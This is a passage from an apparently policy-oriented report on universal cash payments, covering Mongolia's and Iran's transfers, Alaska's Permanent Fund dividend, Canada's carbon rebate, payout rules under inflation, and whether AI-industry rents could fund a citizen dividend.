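Mongolians were less attached to their payments than Alaskans were to theirs. The Sant Maral Foundation, a Mongolian polling organisation, surveys 1,200 people twice a year. Its interviewers told respondents that mining had brought the country considerable wealth, then asked, "How should this money be used?" Yeung and Howes report that the share choosing direct payments to citizens fell from about 20 per cent to about 10 per cent between 2008 and 2014.

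Direct payments were never the most popular choice. Even when support for them peaked during the financial crisis, far more people wanted the state to invest the money or spend it on long-term social development, such as health and education. By 2014 each of these uses was about four times as popular as direct payments. Immediate relief for the poor was as unpopular as direct payments to everyone, so people were not simply turning from universal payments to targeting.

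The surveys measured people's first priority, so someone who most wanted new schools could still have been glad to receive cash. They also can't show whether the payments themselves changed people's minds, because the economy, the copper price and the parties' promises changed over the same years.

Yeung and Howes looked for reasons by interviewing officials and researchers and by holding focus groups with 42 people in a district of the capital and a rural province in September 2014. Many participants thought the money should have gone only to the poor. The poorest families said the payment had become a significant source of income, sometimes their main one, and that they spent it on food, clothing and household goods. Better-off people said it made little difference, and some had not bothered to collect it.

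People also doubted that the country could afford the payments. One academic said everyone knew the economy was in trouble "but still the government kept giving money". Many participants would have preferred kindergartens or more jobs. Academics and officials objected to parties using the payments to win elections.

The focus groups were small, and they met more than two years after the universal payments ended, when the debts were well known. Local social workers recruited the participants, and the meetings took place in governors' offices, where people may have been reluctant to say they simply wanted cash. But the surveys of 1,200 people had similar results, so the participants' preference for public investment is unlikely to be just a product of the setting.

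The low support is hard to reconcile with the protests that broke out whenever a payment was late. One explanation is that people can think a policy wasteful and still want the money the government has promised them. Another is that the protesters came mainly from the minority who supported the payments. The petition for a cash dividend in 2026 attracted more than 100,000 signatures, about 3 per cent of the population, so it too could have come from a minority.

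### Whether recipients stop working

In every interview Yeung and Howes conducted, someone reported that recipients spent the whole monthly payment on alcohol. Interviewees and focus group participants also believed that "free money" discouraged school leavers from looking for jobs. Yeung and Howes had no data to test either claim. David Evans and Anna Popova reviewed studies from many countries for the World Bank in 2014 and found that cash transfers generally did not increase spending on alcohol or tobacco.

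Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how Alaska's dividend affected employment in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018). To estimate what would have happened without the dividend, they combined data from other US states, weighting each state so that the combination resembled Alaska before 1982. After the payments began, the share of Alaskans with a job was almost the same as in this comparison group. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17 per cent.

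Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less because of the dividend, but that recipients' spending created jobs for others, particularly in local services. Their result covers the whole economy, including this extra demand, so it does not rule out that some individuals worked less. It also applies to a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year, which few people could live on.

Iran's transfer was a harder test because it was much larger. Mostafavi Dehzooei (2016), in *Essays in Labor and Development Economics*, puts it at 29 per cent of median household income and mentions a "popular outcry" over the belief that it would make poor people work less. He followed the same households through the programme's first two years, before inflation eroded most of the payment, and compared families by how large the cash was relative to their income.

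He also compared households that received the cash from the start with the roughly one-fifth that applied late and began receiving it three months later. If the transfer discouraged work, the people who received it first should have reduced their hours first. Neither comparison showed a fall in hours worked or in the probability of having a job. In a later version of the study, published in 2018, Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi Dehzooei found that women and self-employed men had, if anything, worked more.

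The comparison with late applicants is weaker, because those families knew that the money was coming and three months is a short time in which to leave a job. The comparison over two years does not have this problem, and its result matches Alaska's. Together these studies are good evidence that payments of this size do not cause many people to stop working. They cannot show what would happen if a permanent payment covered all of a household's basic needs.

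Better evidence that recipients keep working may not increase public support much, because many Mongolians also objected that the payments cost too much and left less money for schools and jobs.

### Carbon rebates and the tax that pays for them

Carbon rebates are another test of whether people who receive a payment will protect its source. A government charges for the carbon dioxide released by burning fuel, then returns some or all of the revenue to residents, usually in equal amounts. Like Iran's 2010 reform, the policy combines higher fuel prices with cash. If the payment wins support for its source, recipients should become more willing to accept the charge.

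For *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times, before, during and after Canada introduced its carbon charge and rebate in 2019. They also surveyed a large sample of Swiss residents. In both countries, many people did not know they received a rebate, and those who knew tended to underestimate the amount.

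This was partly because the payments were hard to notice. Swiss residents receive theirs as a discount on health insurance, and Canadians at first received theirs as a credit on their yearly tax return. The researchers therefore told some respondents how much their household was getting. In Switzerland this raised support for the carbon tax only a little, and in Canada it may have reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. People's views of the rebate depended more on the party they supported than on whether they gained financially.

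In 2022 Canada began depositing its carbon charge rebate directly into bank accounts every three months. By 2024 a family of four in Ontario was receiving C$1,120 a year, and the Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that most households got back more than they paid directly in the charge. The opposition Conservatives still campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025, set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. The last rebate went out that month, and his Liberal Party won the election on 28 April.

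Millions of households lost a regular payment, yet the governing party did not suffer for it. Petrol also immediately became about 17 cents a litre cheaper for those households. Drivers see the price of fuel every week, but they received the rebate only four times a year.

Alaska's dividend is easier to defend than a carbon rebate because it comes from past oil revenue and investments rather than from a charge residents pay at the pump. That advantage shrinks when the state runs short of money. If legislators have to introduce an income tax to keep paying large dividends, residents will see the cost on their payslips, and the dividend will begin to look more like Canada's rebate.

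### What a strong defence depends on

People have defended payments most strongly when a government tried to withhold a known sum from those who depended on it. Iranians complained when officials removed them from the list of recipients, and Mongolians protested when promised money came late. People resisted less when the reductions were less visible, as when inflation lowered the value of payments in Iran and the yearly budget reduced them in Alaska.

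Recipients are also more likely to keep their payments when they belong to a group with its own organisations or a strong claim to public sympathy. American pensioners have both. Bolivia kept raising its old-age pension as gas revenue fell, and Mongolia kept paying children after it stopped paying adults. But paying only the old or the young is also cheaper than paying everyone, so cost rather than politics could explain much of the difference.

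Public support is weaker when people can see what the payment costs them. Mongolians associated the cash with debt, and Canadians associated the rebate with expensive petrol. Alaskans, by contrast, could vote in 1999 to protect the fund without giving up services or paying a tax.

Alaskans' sense that they own the oil wealth probably helps explain why the state has never abolished the dividend, but it did not prevent the cuts.

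## How different payout rules behave under inflation and falling markets

A payout rule determines who loses when prices rise or markets fall. A fixed payment buys less as prices rise. An indexed payment keeps its value but can exhaust the fund, while a payment set as a share of the fund's value falls when the fund does. But a rule protects recipients only if the government has to follow it, and Alaskans have spent years arguing over constitutional amendments that would require their government to follow its payout rule.

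### Three rules applied to one fund

Suppose a government starts with a fund of 100 and pays out 5 at the beginning of the first year. The money left in the fund earns 7 per cent a year, except in year three, when it loses 30 per cent. Prices rise by 3 per cent a year. The government could set later payments in three ways:

- pay 5 every year
- raise the payment by 3 per cent a year to match prices
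- pay 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years

The last option is a percent-of-market-value draw, which here pays a percentage of the fund's average value at the start of the current year and the four years before it. The calculation assumes that the fund was worth 100 in each year before payments began. In year four, the five values are 100, 100, 101.65, 103.40 and 68.84, which average 94.78, so the payment is 4.74. Prices are 9.3 per cent higher than in year one, so 4.74 buys what 4.34 bought then.

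The table gives every amount in year-one prices. "Fund left" is the balance at the end of the year.

| Year | Fixed payment | Fund left | Indexed payment | Fund left | 5% of average value | Fund left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 98.7 | 5.00 | 98.7 | 5.00 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 4.85 | 97.5 | 5.00 | 97.3 | 4.87 | 97.5 |
| 3 | 4.71 | 63.0 | 5.00 | 62.7 | 4.76 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 4.58 | 60.7 | 5.00 | 60.0 | 4.34 | 60.9 |
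| 5 | 4.44 | 58.5 | 5.00 | 57.1 | 3.93 | 59.2 |
| 6 | 4.31 | 56.3 | 5.00 | 54.1 | 3.55 | 57.8 |
| 7 | 4.19 | 54.1 | 5.00 | 51.1 | 3.17 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 4.07 | 52.0 | 5.00 | 47.8 | 2.81 | 56.1 |
| 9 | 3.95 | 49.9 | 5.00 | 44.5 | 2.74 | 55.4 |
| 10 | 3.83 | 47.9 | 5.00 | 41.0 | 2.69 | 54.8 |

Indexation pays recipients the most over the ten years, 50 compared with 43.9 from the fixed payment and 37.9 from the share of value. If returns stayed at 7 per cent after year ten, the indexed payment would exhaust the fund in year 20. The fixed payment would last until year 37, but by then 5 would buy only what 1.7 bought at the start. The share of value is best for the fund and would never empty it, because it always leaves most of the money behind.

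With averaging, the payment falls a little each year until year eight, when the last value from before the crash leaves the average. Without it, the payment in year four would drop to 5 per cent of 68.84, or 3.44 before adjusting for inflation. Delaying the full cut takes more money out of the fund, since the payment in year four is 6.9 per cent of the fund's actual value.

The indexed payment would exhaust the fund in year 37 even without the crash. After 3 per cent inflation, a 7 per cent return is worth about 3.9 per cent, too little to support a payment of 5 for ever. A first payment of about 3.7 would have kept the fund's real value steady in normal years. This is why Norway's decision to assume a real return of 3 per cent matters so much.

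A fixed payment loses real value much faster when inflation is high. At 3 per cent a year, the payment keeps 86 per cent of its real value after five years. At 35 per cent, the rate Iran reached in 2013, it keeps 74 per cent after one year, 41 per cent after three and 22 per cent after five.

Indexation would protect recipients from this, but it would be very expensive. If the imaginary fund earned 7 per cent every year while prices rose by 35 per cent, the payment would have to reach 22.4 by year six, and the fund could not pay in full in year eight. Returns would probably rise with inflation, especially if the fund held foreign assets that gained value as the local currency fell, but Iran's transfer had no such fund.

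### Why a legislature can undo its own rule

A legislature normally has the same lawmaking power as its predecessor, so it can repeal or replace any statute it inherits. Sometimes it can bypass a statute without repealing it. Alaska's legislature left the dividend formula in law but approved smaller payments in the yearly budget, which the 2017 court ruling allowed.

The 2018 law that limits the draw from the Permanent Fund has the same weakness. At a hearing in March 2025, Senator Jesse Kiehl asked whether a new governor could have the fund's assets sold to turn paper gains into spendable income, then use $17 billion for anything. Deven Mitchell, who runs the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), answered yes, according to the minutes in the Alaska Legislature's *Senate Finance Committee* (2025). Spending the earnings reserve would take only a simple majority in each chamber and the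 governor's signature.

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes an older example. The US Social Security Act of 1935 planned for a large reserve built from payroll taxes, but within four years Congress had largely abandoned that plan and begun paying pensions mostly out of current contributions. It did so partly because business groups, and even many supporters of the New Deal, worried about putting so much wealth under political control, and not simply to free up money to spend.

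### What each protection secures

A government that wants to bind its successors has to give someone else, such as a court, the voters or the owner of an account, the power to stop them.

| Protection | What it secures | How the payment can still shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional guarantee | The payout rule | Voters amend the rule, or legislators find a gap in its wording |
| Independent board | The management of the fund | The legislature approves a smaller payment |
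| Earmarking | The source of the money | The revenue falls, or the legislature repeals the earmark |
| Individually owned accounts | Money already credited to people | The government stops new deposits or restricts withdrawals |

If a constitution requires the state to pay a dividend under "a formula set by law", recipients can sue when legislators ignore the formula, but they cannot stop legislators from replacing it with one that pays less. The guarantee is much harder to weaken if the constitution specifies the percentage itself.

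Canada's main public pension fund is the Hoover Institution's best example of an independent board. The board appoints the managers and decides how to invest more than C$700 billion, which the law keeps separate from general government finances. The federal government needs broad provincial agreement to change the governing law, and that requirement probably protects the fund more than the board does. Federal approval similarly helps protect the Eastern Cherokee payments.

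Alaska has a board too, but it does not set the dividend and cannot force the legislature to protect the fund from inflation. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026), an AI-drafted article, reports that the board counts a $4.6 billion shortfall in inflation protection over the past decade. Legislators told the corporation to include a separate $4 billion transfer from 2022, which would reduce the shortfall to $573 million, but the board objected.

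Earmarking keeps money out of the general budget but does not guarantee the amount, as Bolivia found when its gas tax revenue shrank. An earmark in an ordinary law is also easy to remove, and Alberta removed its own after two years. In April 2026 the Alaska Senate voted 17 to 3 for an amendment that would make an exception to the state's constitutional ban on earmarks to allow a dedicated fund for public education, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate advances constitutional amendment to establish education fund* (2026).

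Individual accounts turn a political promise into something closer to property, especially when people can withdraw the money, which Mongolians cannot do with theirs. In May 2026 the Alaska House passed a version of a savings bill that covered depositing dividends into investment accounts (Alaska Legislature, *Senate Journal*, 2026). Such an account could protect dividends already paid but could not make the state keep paying them. Governments can also take over private accounts, as Argentina's did with private pension accounts in 2008, giving the owners a claim on the state pension instead.

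### The proposal to merge Alaska's two accounts

In March 2025 the Senate Finance Committee proposed combining the Permanent Fund's protected principal with the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend. The Alaska Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 14* (2025) would let legislators withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years, plus investment costs, and bar them from spending the rest. It does not mention a dividend. Representative Calvin Schrage, an independent, introduced a matching proposal in the House.

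The fund's trustees have supported a merger for more than 20 years. According to the Alaska Legislature's *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw*, the merger would raise the share of the fund under constitutional protection from about 73 per cent to 95 per cent and leave the size of the dividend to legislators.

Supporters also worry that the current system could fail to produce the yearly draw even when the fund as a whole is healthy, because the state can spend only realised earnings. In January 2025 the reserve held $9.4 billion. The state had already committed $4.8 billion of this, and another $1.7 billion was gains on unsold assets, which left $2.9 billion to spend. Mitchell told senators that the legislature's finance director, Alexei Painter, had estimated a 46 per cent chance that a draw would fail. In January 2026 Painter put the chance at roughly one in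 three over the following decade, Alaska News reports, and the fund then had a very good year.

Opponents of a merger think the draw should fail if the earnings run out, because this limit stops legislators from spending the principal. *The Great Debate*, published on the conservative news site Must Read Alaska, argues that a merger would remove the principal's legal protection and turn a savings account into a guaranteed source of money for government.

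Keithley makes the same case with numbers. The fund's return after inflation was below 5 per cent in 19 of 48 years, including six of the last ten. A 5 per cent draw in those years would have reduced the fund's real value. Counting years overstates the danger, since the fund keeps any return above 5 per cent in good years, which can make up for bad ones. The long-run average matters more, and on that point the critics have some support from the trustees' side. Mitchell thought 5 per cent was a good limit but told senators that the fund's advisers frequently called it a high target.

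Bruce Tangeman, a former state revenue commissioner, suggested a compromise that would limit the draw to 5 per cent or the fund's average earnings over the previous three years, whichever is lower. Keithley said he might support this if the average covered five years and counted only earnings above inflation. That version would protect the principal well, but it would be very hard on anyone who relied on the money. The imaginary fund would pay nothing from year four to year eight, because the 30 per cent loss would outweigh the four good years in each average.

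### Proposals to guarantee the dividend

In January 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a guarantee for the dividend. The Alaska Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 23* (2026) would merge the Permanent Fund's accounts, limit the draw to 5 per cent and send half of every draw to residents without legislators voting on the dividend. Legislators could still choose a smaller draw, but every dollar they cut from dividends would also cut a dollar from services, which would remove most of their reason to reduce the payment.

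The guarantee would have been expensive, since half of the draw for fiscal year 2027 is $1.3 billion more than the state budgeted for dividends. The Alaska Governor's Office said in *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation* that the amendment would end the yearly debate over how much of the dividend the legislature takes. The amendment was part of a plan that also included a sales tax, some higher oil taxes and a 1 per cent limit on the growth of state spending. Sabbatini and Ruel (2026) report in *34th Alaska Legislature ends regular session after passing dozens of bills* that legislators were sceptical about much of the plan.

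Six senators had proposed a different guarantee in 2025, an amendment that would limit the draw to 5.5 per cent and require voters to approve any change in the amount set aside for dividends (LegiPlex, *Alaska Senate Bill SJR5*, 2025).

Keithley opposes merging the accounts on its own but would accept it with a guaranteed dividend and a spending limit tied to the size of the private economy. In *The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) calculates that a dividend of half the draw would cost about $975 million (29 per cent) a year less than the current formula between fiscal years 2028 and 2036. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins told Heckart that he also wants a new formula based on the fund's market value.

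A constitutional amendment needs the votes of 14 of the 20 senators and 27 of the 40 representatives, but not the governor's signature, before it can go to the voters. Dividend supporters have struggled to reach this threshold. In an earlier vote, senators voted 14 to 6 against bringing Bill Wielechowski's proposed guarantee out of committee, according to the Juneau Empire's *Senate votes down amendment to protect the PFD in the Constitution*. Governor Dunleavy tried again in 2021. The leaders of both chambers appeared at his news conference, but Alaska Public Media's *New proposal from Gov Dunleavy would put PFD in constitution* (2021) described the necessary two-thirds support as "far from assured".

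None of the recent proposals reached the ballot in November 2026. The Senate's merger plan had not moved since a hearing in April 2025, according to LegiList's *SJR 14* (2025). FastDemocracy's *HJR 10* (2025) shows that the House version went to the Finance Committee that May and stopped there. Dunleavy's guarantee never left the Senate Finance Committee. Sabbatini and Ruel report that legislators lost interest in a long-term fiscal plan when the war in Iran raised oil prices. The new legislature that meets in January 2027 will have to start again, so voters could not decide before the November 2028 general election.

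### The case against a strong guarantee

A guaranteed dividend leaves other spending to absorb the loss in a bad year. In fiscal year 2025 Alaska had about $6.26 billion of unrestricted revenue, including $3.66 billion drawn from the Permanent Fund. If half of that draw had gone to dividends, $4.43 billion would have remained for services. If the state's other revenue then fell by half, services would lose $1.3 billion, or 29 per cent of their money, while the dividend stayed the same. Legislators could avoid cutting schools and police only by raising taxes or using savings.

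Some supporters would welcome that pressure. Dividend cuts fall harder on poor households than taxes do, so a guarantee that pushed legislators towards an income tax could make the budget fairer. But legislators might instead cut school funding, which poor families also depend on.

A guarantee could allow for emergencies, for example by letting three quarters of legislators vote to suspend the payment. Alaska's experience with its Constitutional Budget Reserve suggests that they would use this power. Spending from the reserve also requires a three-quarters vote, but legislators still ran it down from $16 billion to under $3 billion between 2014 and 2020, when most of them wanted to avoid the alternatives.

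A bad formula could last a long time if it has no exit provision. Once a rule is in Alaska's constitution, seven senators can keep a proposal to change it off the ballot. If Alaskans had put the 1982 dividend formula in the constitution, the state would have owed residents 59 per cent of the draw in fiscal year 2027. Dunleavy and Keithley both support a constitutional dividend but propose less than that.

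Minnesota's constitution used to let schools receive only the interest and dividends from a permanent school fund, roughly 2.5 per cent of its value a year. Indivisible Twin Cities, which campaigned for a change, says the $2.3 billion fund had grown by nearly 8 per cent a year over the past decade (*What Constitutional Amendment?*, 2026). In November 2026 voters approved larger payments, which give the Minneapolis and St. Paul school districts about $1 million more a year each (Dernbach, *Minnesota voters approve school funding boost without raising taxes*, 2026). They had good reason, because the old limit had protected the fund at the expense of the children it was meant to help. But they were also being offered more money without higher taxes, and voters might find an unsustainable payout just as attractive.

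## How AI profits differ from oil and mineral rents

In late 2026, the AI industry had far more revenue than rent to fund a dividend. The companies that supply AI chips earned very large profits, while the best-known developers of AI models had lost a lot of money. Private investors own these companies from the start, whereas governments own most oilfields. If AI succeeds, it could also reduce the wage tax revenue that governments depend on.

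### Revenue, share value and rent

AI rent is the profit that AI companies or their suppliers earn above the normal return on their investment, because what they sell is scarce or they face little competition. Suppose a company has invested $100 billion that could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere. If it makes a profit of $25 billion, $10 billion is the normal return and $15 billion is rent. If it makes a profit of $10 billion, it has no rent to share, even if its sales are high.

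Revenue can therefore be large when there is no rent at all. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had sales running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. But it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

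A company's share value depends on the profits investors expect it to make. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) valued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about $1.6 trillion, counting every share it might have to issue. At that value, an 8 per cent annual return would require profits of $128 billion a year, assuming profits never grow. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, reports that in May Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter. Nearly all of its share value therefore depended on profits it had not yet made.

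A government that buys AI shares at the market price pays for the expected rent in advance, so it can expect only a normal return. It gains rent if it gets the shares for less than they are worth or taxes the profits later. Technology companies also reinvest most of their profits and pay shareholders very little, so a public owner might have to sell shares to fund payments to citizens (Cameron 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*).

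The AI industry is still small compared with a national economy. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a newsletter summarizing another report, puts generative AI revenue in mid-2026 at 0.42 per cent of US GDP. That is roughly $130 billion, or less than $400 per American, before costs. Iran's cash transfer cost 6.1 per cent of the country's GDP in its first year, more than 14 times as large a share. AI revenue is growing quickly, so this comparison may soon be out of date.

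### Chipmakers earn the clearest rents

The Bank for International Settlements describes AI as a supply chain with computer chips and memory at its base. Data centres and cloud services come next, followed by training data. Developers use all of these to build models, and other companies turn the models into applications.

The chip company Nvidia is the clearest example of rent. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it reported a net profit of $72.9 billion. A 10 per cent return on the book value of its shareholders' stake, $79.3 billion, would have been about $8 billion, so by this measure some $65 billion of the profit was rent. Book value leaves out most of what Nvidia spent on research in earlier years, but doubling the capital to allow for this still leaves $57 billion of rent.

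More recent estimates by the investor Apoorv Agrawal, reported by Fighter's World in *AI Supercycle Economics Part 1*, also show chip companies taking most of the profit. He estimates that AI revenue rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $435 billion in 2026. His revenue total covers chips, infrastructure and applications, so it probably counts some money more than once, such as when an application company pays a data centre for computing and the data centre spends that money on chips.

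Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain why chips are so profitable. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and AI chips are on course to take 60 per cent of the output of one of its leading production processes in 2026, up from 9 per cent in 2025. A new competitor can't build similar factories quickly, and Nvidia and the big cloud companies already have contracts for several years of supply. TSMC and Nvidia charge less than buyers would pay, so companies with a contract also get some of the rent.

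Cloud companies may earn less rent. The four largest were expected to invest $665 billion in 2026. At a normal return of 10 per cent, they would need $66.5 billion a year in extra profit from that investment before they earned any rent on it. Chip rents could also fall when new factories open, since part of the current profit comes from a shortage.

### The case that users keep most of the gain

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that model developers will struggle to earn lasting rents because their customers can easily leave. A Facebook user who leaves loses contact with friends, but a business can often switch to a different AI model by changing a setting. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leading companies can charge. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote in May 2026, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of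 output, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Competition also forces developers to spend what they earn. The cost of training a leading model has risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016, so a company that takes profits instead of reinvesting them soon falls behind. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s but spent its revenue trying to stay ahead and needed a rescue by 1980.

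The number of competitors has also grown. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. Prices fell over the same period. Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing for two months after a poorly received model, while Google gained customers and Amazon released its first open model.

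If a law firm saves $1 million by using AI and pays the developer $50,000, the other $950,000 goes to the firm, its staff or its clients. A tax on AI companies can't reach that money. A government could still collect some of it through ordinary taxes on profits, wages and spending, but that revenue would look like any other, and citizens would have no obvious "AI profits" to claim a share of.

Anthropic's sales are some evidence against this view. If customers saw cheap and expensive models as interchangeable, few would pay 22 times as much for Claude. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. Terrats runs a company that builds on Claude, but the figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. However, many of Anthropic's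 largest customers have no long-term contract, and two clients provide nearly a quarter of its revenue.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo also accept one major exception. If a company's models help it build better models faster than its rivals can, its lead could grow and competition would no longer hold down its prices. So far, there is much stronger evidence of large rents in chips than in models.

### Oil and AI compared

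Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay before anyone pumped oil there, but no government owned Claude or ChatGPT when investors paid to build them. A government that wants the rent from AI therefore has to tax it, buy it or take it from owners who can lobby and sue. Governments already collect some of this rent through ordinary taxes, such as the 21 per cent US federal tax on corporate profits.

Supporters of public ownership argue that citizens have a claim on AI profits. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes US senator Bernie Sanders's argument that AI companies built their models from the collective work of creators in the US and around the world. This resembles Thomas Paine's argument about land. But the Hoover Institution points out that AI's value depends on continued private innovation. If a heavy tax drives away an oil company, the oil remains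 for someone else to extract, whereas a tax that stops a company from developing a model may leave nothing to share. Some of what looks like rent is also the reward that persuaded investors to take the risk.

An oilfield can't move abroad, but an AI company can build its next data centre in another country or register its patents and software where taxes are low. Its existing data centres and chip factories are much harder to move, and so are its customers. A government could collect a tax on the use of AI models wherever the customers are. *Position* (2026) proposes such a "token tax", though for other reasons. It would work much like an oil royalty, which a company owes even if it makes no profit. A company with sales of $100 million, costs of $95 million and a normal profit of $5 million earns no rent, but a 5 per cent tax on its sales would take all of that profit unless it could raise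 its prices.

Taxing the rent itself requires measuring it. For oil, a government can count the barrels, look up the market price and subtract the costs. AI companies' accounts are much harder to interpret. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, while Landymore says OpenAI's $13.5 billion operating loss in one quarter was more than all of Anthropic's operating losses in its history. Both can be true only if more than $28.5 billion of Anthropic's 2025 loss came from outside its operations, for example from changes in the accounting value of its financial obligations. Nobody can say exactly how much of the profit at a company like Google comes from AI, because it uses AI in search, advertising and cloud services.

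AI doesn't run out as oil does, but the rent from a particular model can disappear within months if a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. Alaska had decades to turn oil income into savings. A government might have much less time to collect the rent from any one AI company, and would have to keep working out which companies were earning it.

AI rents also go to fewer countries. Nvidia and leading AI developers are in the United States, TSMC is in Taiwan, and the main memory makers are in South Korea and the United States. Many poor countries have oil or minerals, which is why Segal thought that sharing resource rents could greatly reduce world poverty. Most of these countries have no large AI company to tax, so they could only tax the use of AI or depend on richer countries to share their rents.

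### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The company was unprofitable under standard accounting rules and had committed to spending $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, according to the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*).

The first-day prices below come from another Associated Press story, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026). The later prices come from three Fortune articles by Forlini, Terrats and Nolan (2026), including *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*.

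| Date | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| 20 November, during trading | about $86 | 4% higher |
| By 26 November | below $83 | lower |
| Highest price by 4 December | $123.20 | 48% higher |
| 4 December | about $120 | 45% higher |

A government that owned a tenth of Anthropic would have had a stake worth about $201 billion at the first trade and less than $150 billion a week later. The company's sales and costs could hardly have changed that much in a week, so the stake lost value because investors changed their minds about the company's future.

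Two weeks of trading is too short a period to judge how volatile the shares will be over several years, and new shares often move a lot. Oil is volatile too, as the wartime price jump in 2026 showed. But a higher oil price brings in cash as soon as the state sells or taxes the oil, whereas a higher share price brings in no cash until the owner sells.

A government could average the value of its shares over five years, as Alaska does with its fund. Buying shares in several AI companies might help less, because their prices often fall together. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8 per cent and those of the data centre company CoreWeave fell 12 per cent, partly because of the news about OpenAI's revenue. Zuckerman notes that seven large technology companies with major AI investments make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A crash in AI shares would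 therefore reduce what the government collects in taxes on investment gains at the same time as its AI fund lost value.

### When AI also weakens taxes on wages

Alaska's dividend competes with schools and police for money because the state has no income tax to pay for them. The US federal government has an income tax, but most of its revenue depends on wages. According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income taxes raised 49 per cent of federal revenue in fiscal year 2024 and payroll taxes raised 35 per cent, compared with 11 per cent from the corporate income tax. An AI dividend could therefore face the same conflict as Alaska's if AI reduced the share of national income that goes to workers.

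Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers get 60, which the government taxes at 30 per cent, and owners of businesses and property get 40, taxed at 15 per cent. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If AI moves 10 from workers to owners, the government collects 15 + 7.5 = 22.5. If a new tax on AI profits then raises 2, the government needs 1.5 of that to maintain its existing services, which leaves 0.5 for a dividend.

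In this example, the government would get back to 24 if the economy grew by about 6.7 per cent, but it might then need to spend more on unemployment benefits and retraining. The government could also change its taxes. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest relying more on consumption taxes, which raise money whether people spend wages, profits or dividends.

In one way, relying on AI profits would be worse than Alaska's reliance on oil. A high oil price gives Alaska more money without reducing its other revenue. AI could raise revenue from profits while cutting revenue from wages, so the dividend and public services might compete for money even in good years. However, the federal government already has a system for collecting income tax, whereas Alaska would have to rebuild one.

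Economists disagree about whether wages will lose much of their share of national income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts the US labour share at around 60 per cent and describes it as remarkably stable for over a century. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers only nonfarm businesses, fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Much of that fall happened before companies began using generative AI, so AI can't be the main cause.

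Forecasts differ even more. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do almost any mental work better and more cheaply than people, and that labour's share of income could then fall towards zero. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years and modestly widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour. He relied on estimates of what AI could do in 2023, and models have become much more capable since.

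Garicano and Saa-Requejo give a better reason to expect slow change, which is that companies have to reorganize their work, get access to data and overcome resistance before they can replace many people. The Stanford AI Index for 2026 found that companies used AI agents for less than a tenth of activity in nearly every business function.

Current statistics can't settle whether AI is reducing the labour share. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues say in a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper that there is no standard framework for connecting AI to the main economic statistics. A large fall in the labour share is a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that AI has started one.

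### Governments that depend less on their citizens

A rentier state gets much of its income from rents, such as oil revenue, rather than from taxing its people. Moss explained the resource curse by arguing that such a government can ignore its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes a large body of research that also links oil to autocracy and civil conflict.

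Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this argument to AI in a 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*. They say governments build schools and roads partly because educated, productive people pay more tax. If AI does most of the work, they argue, governments will collect most of their money from AI companies and other businesses, and will gain little by educating workers. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

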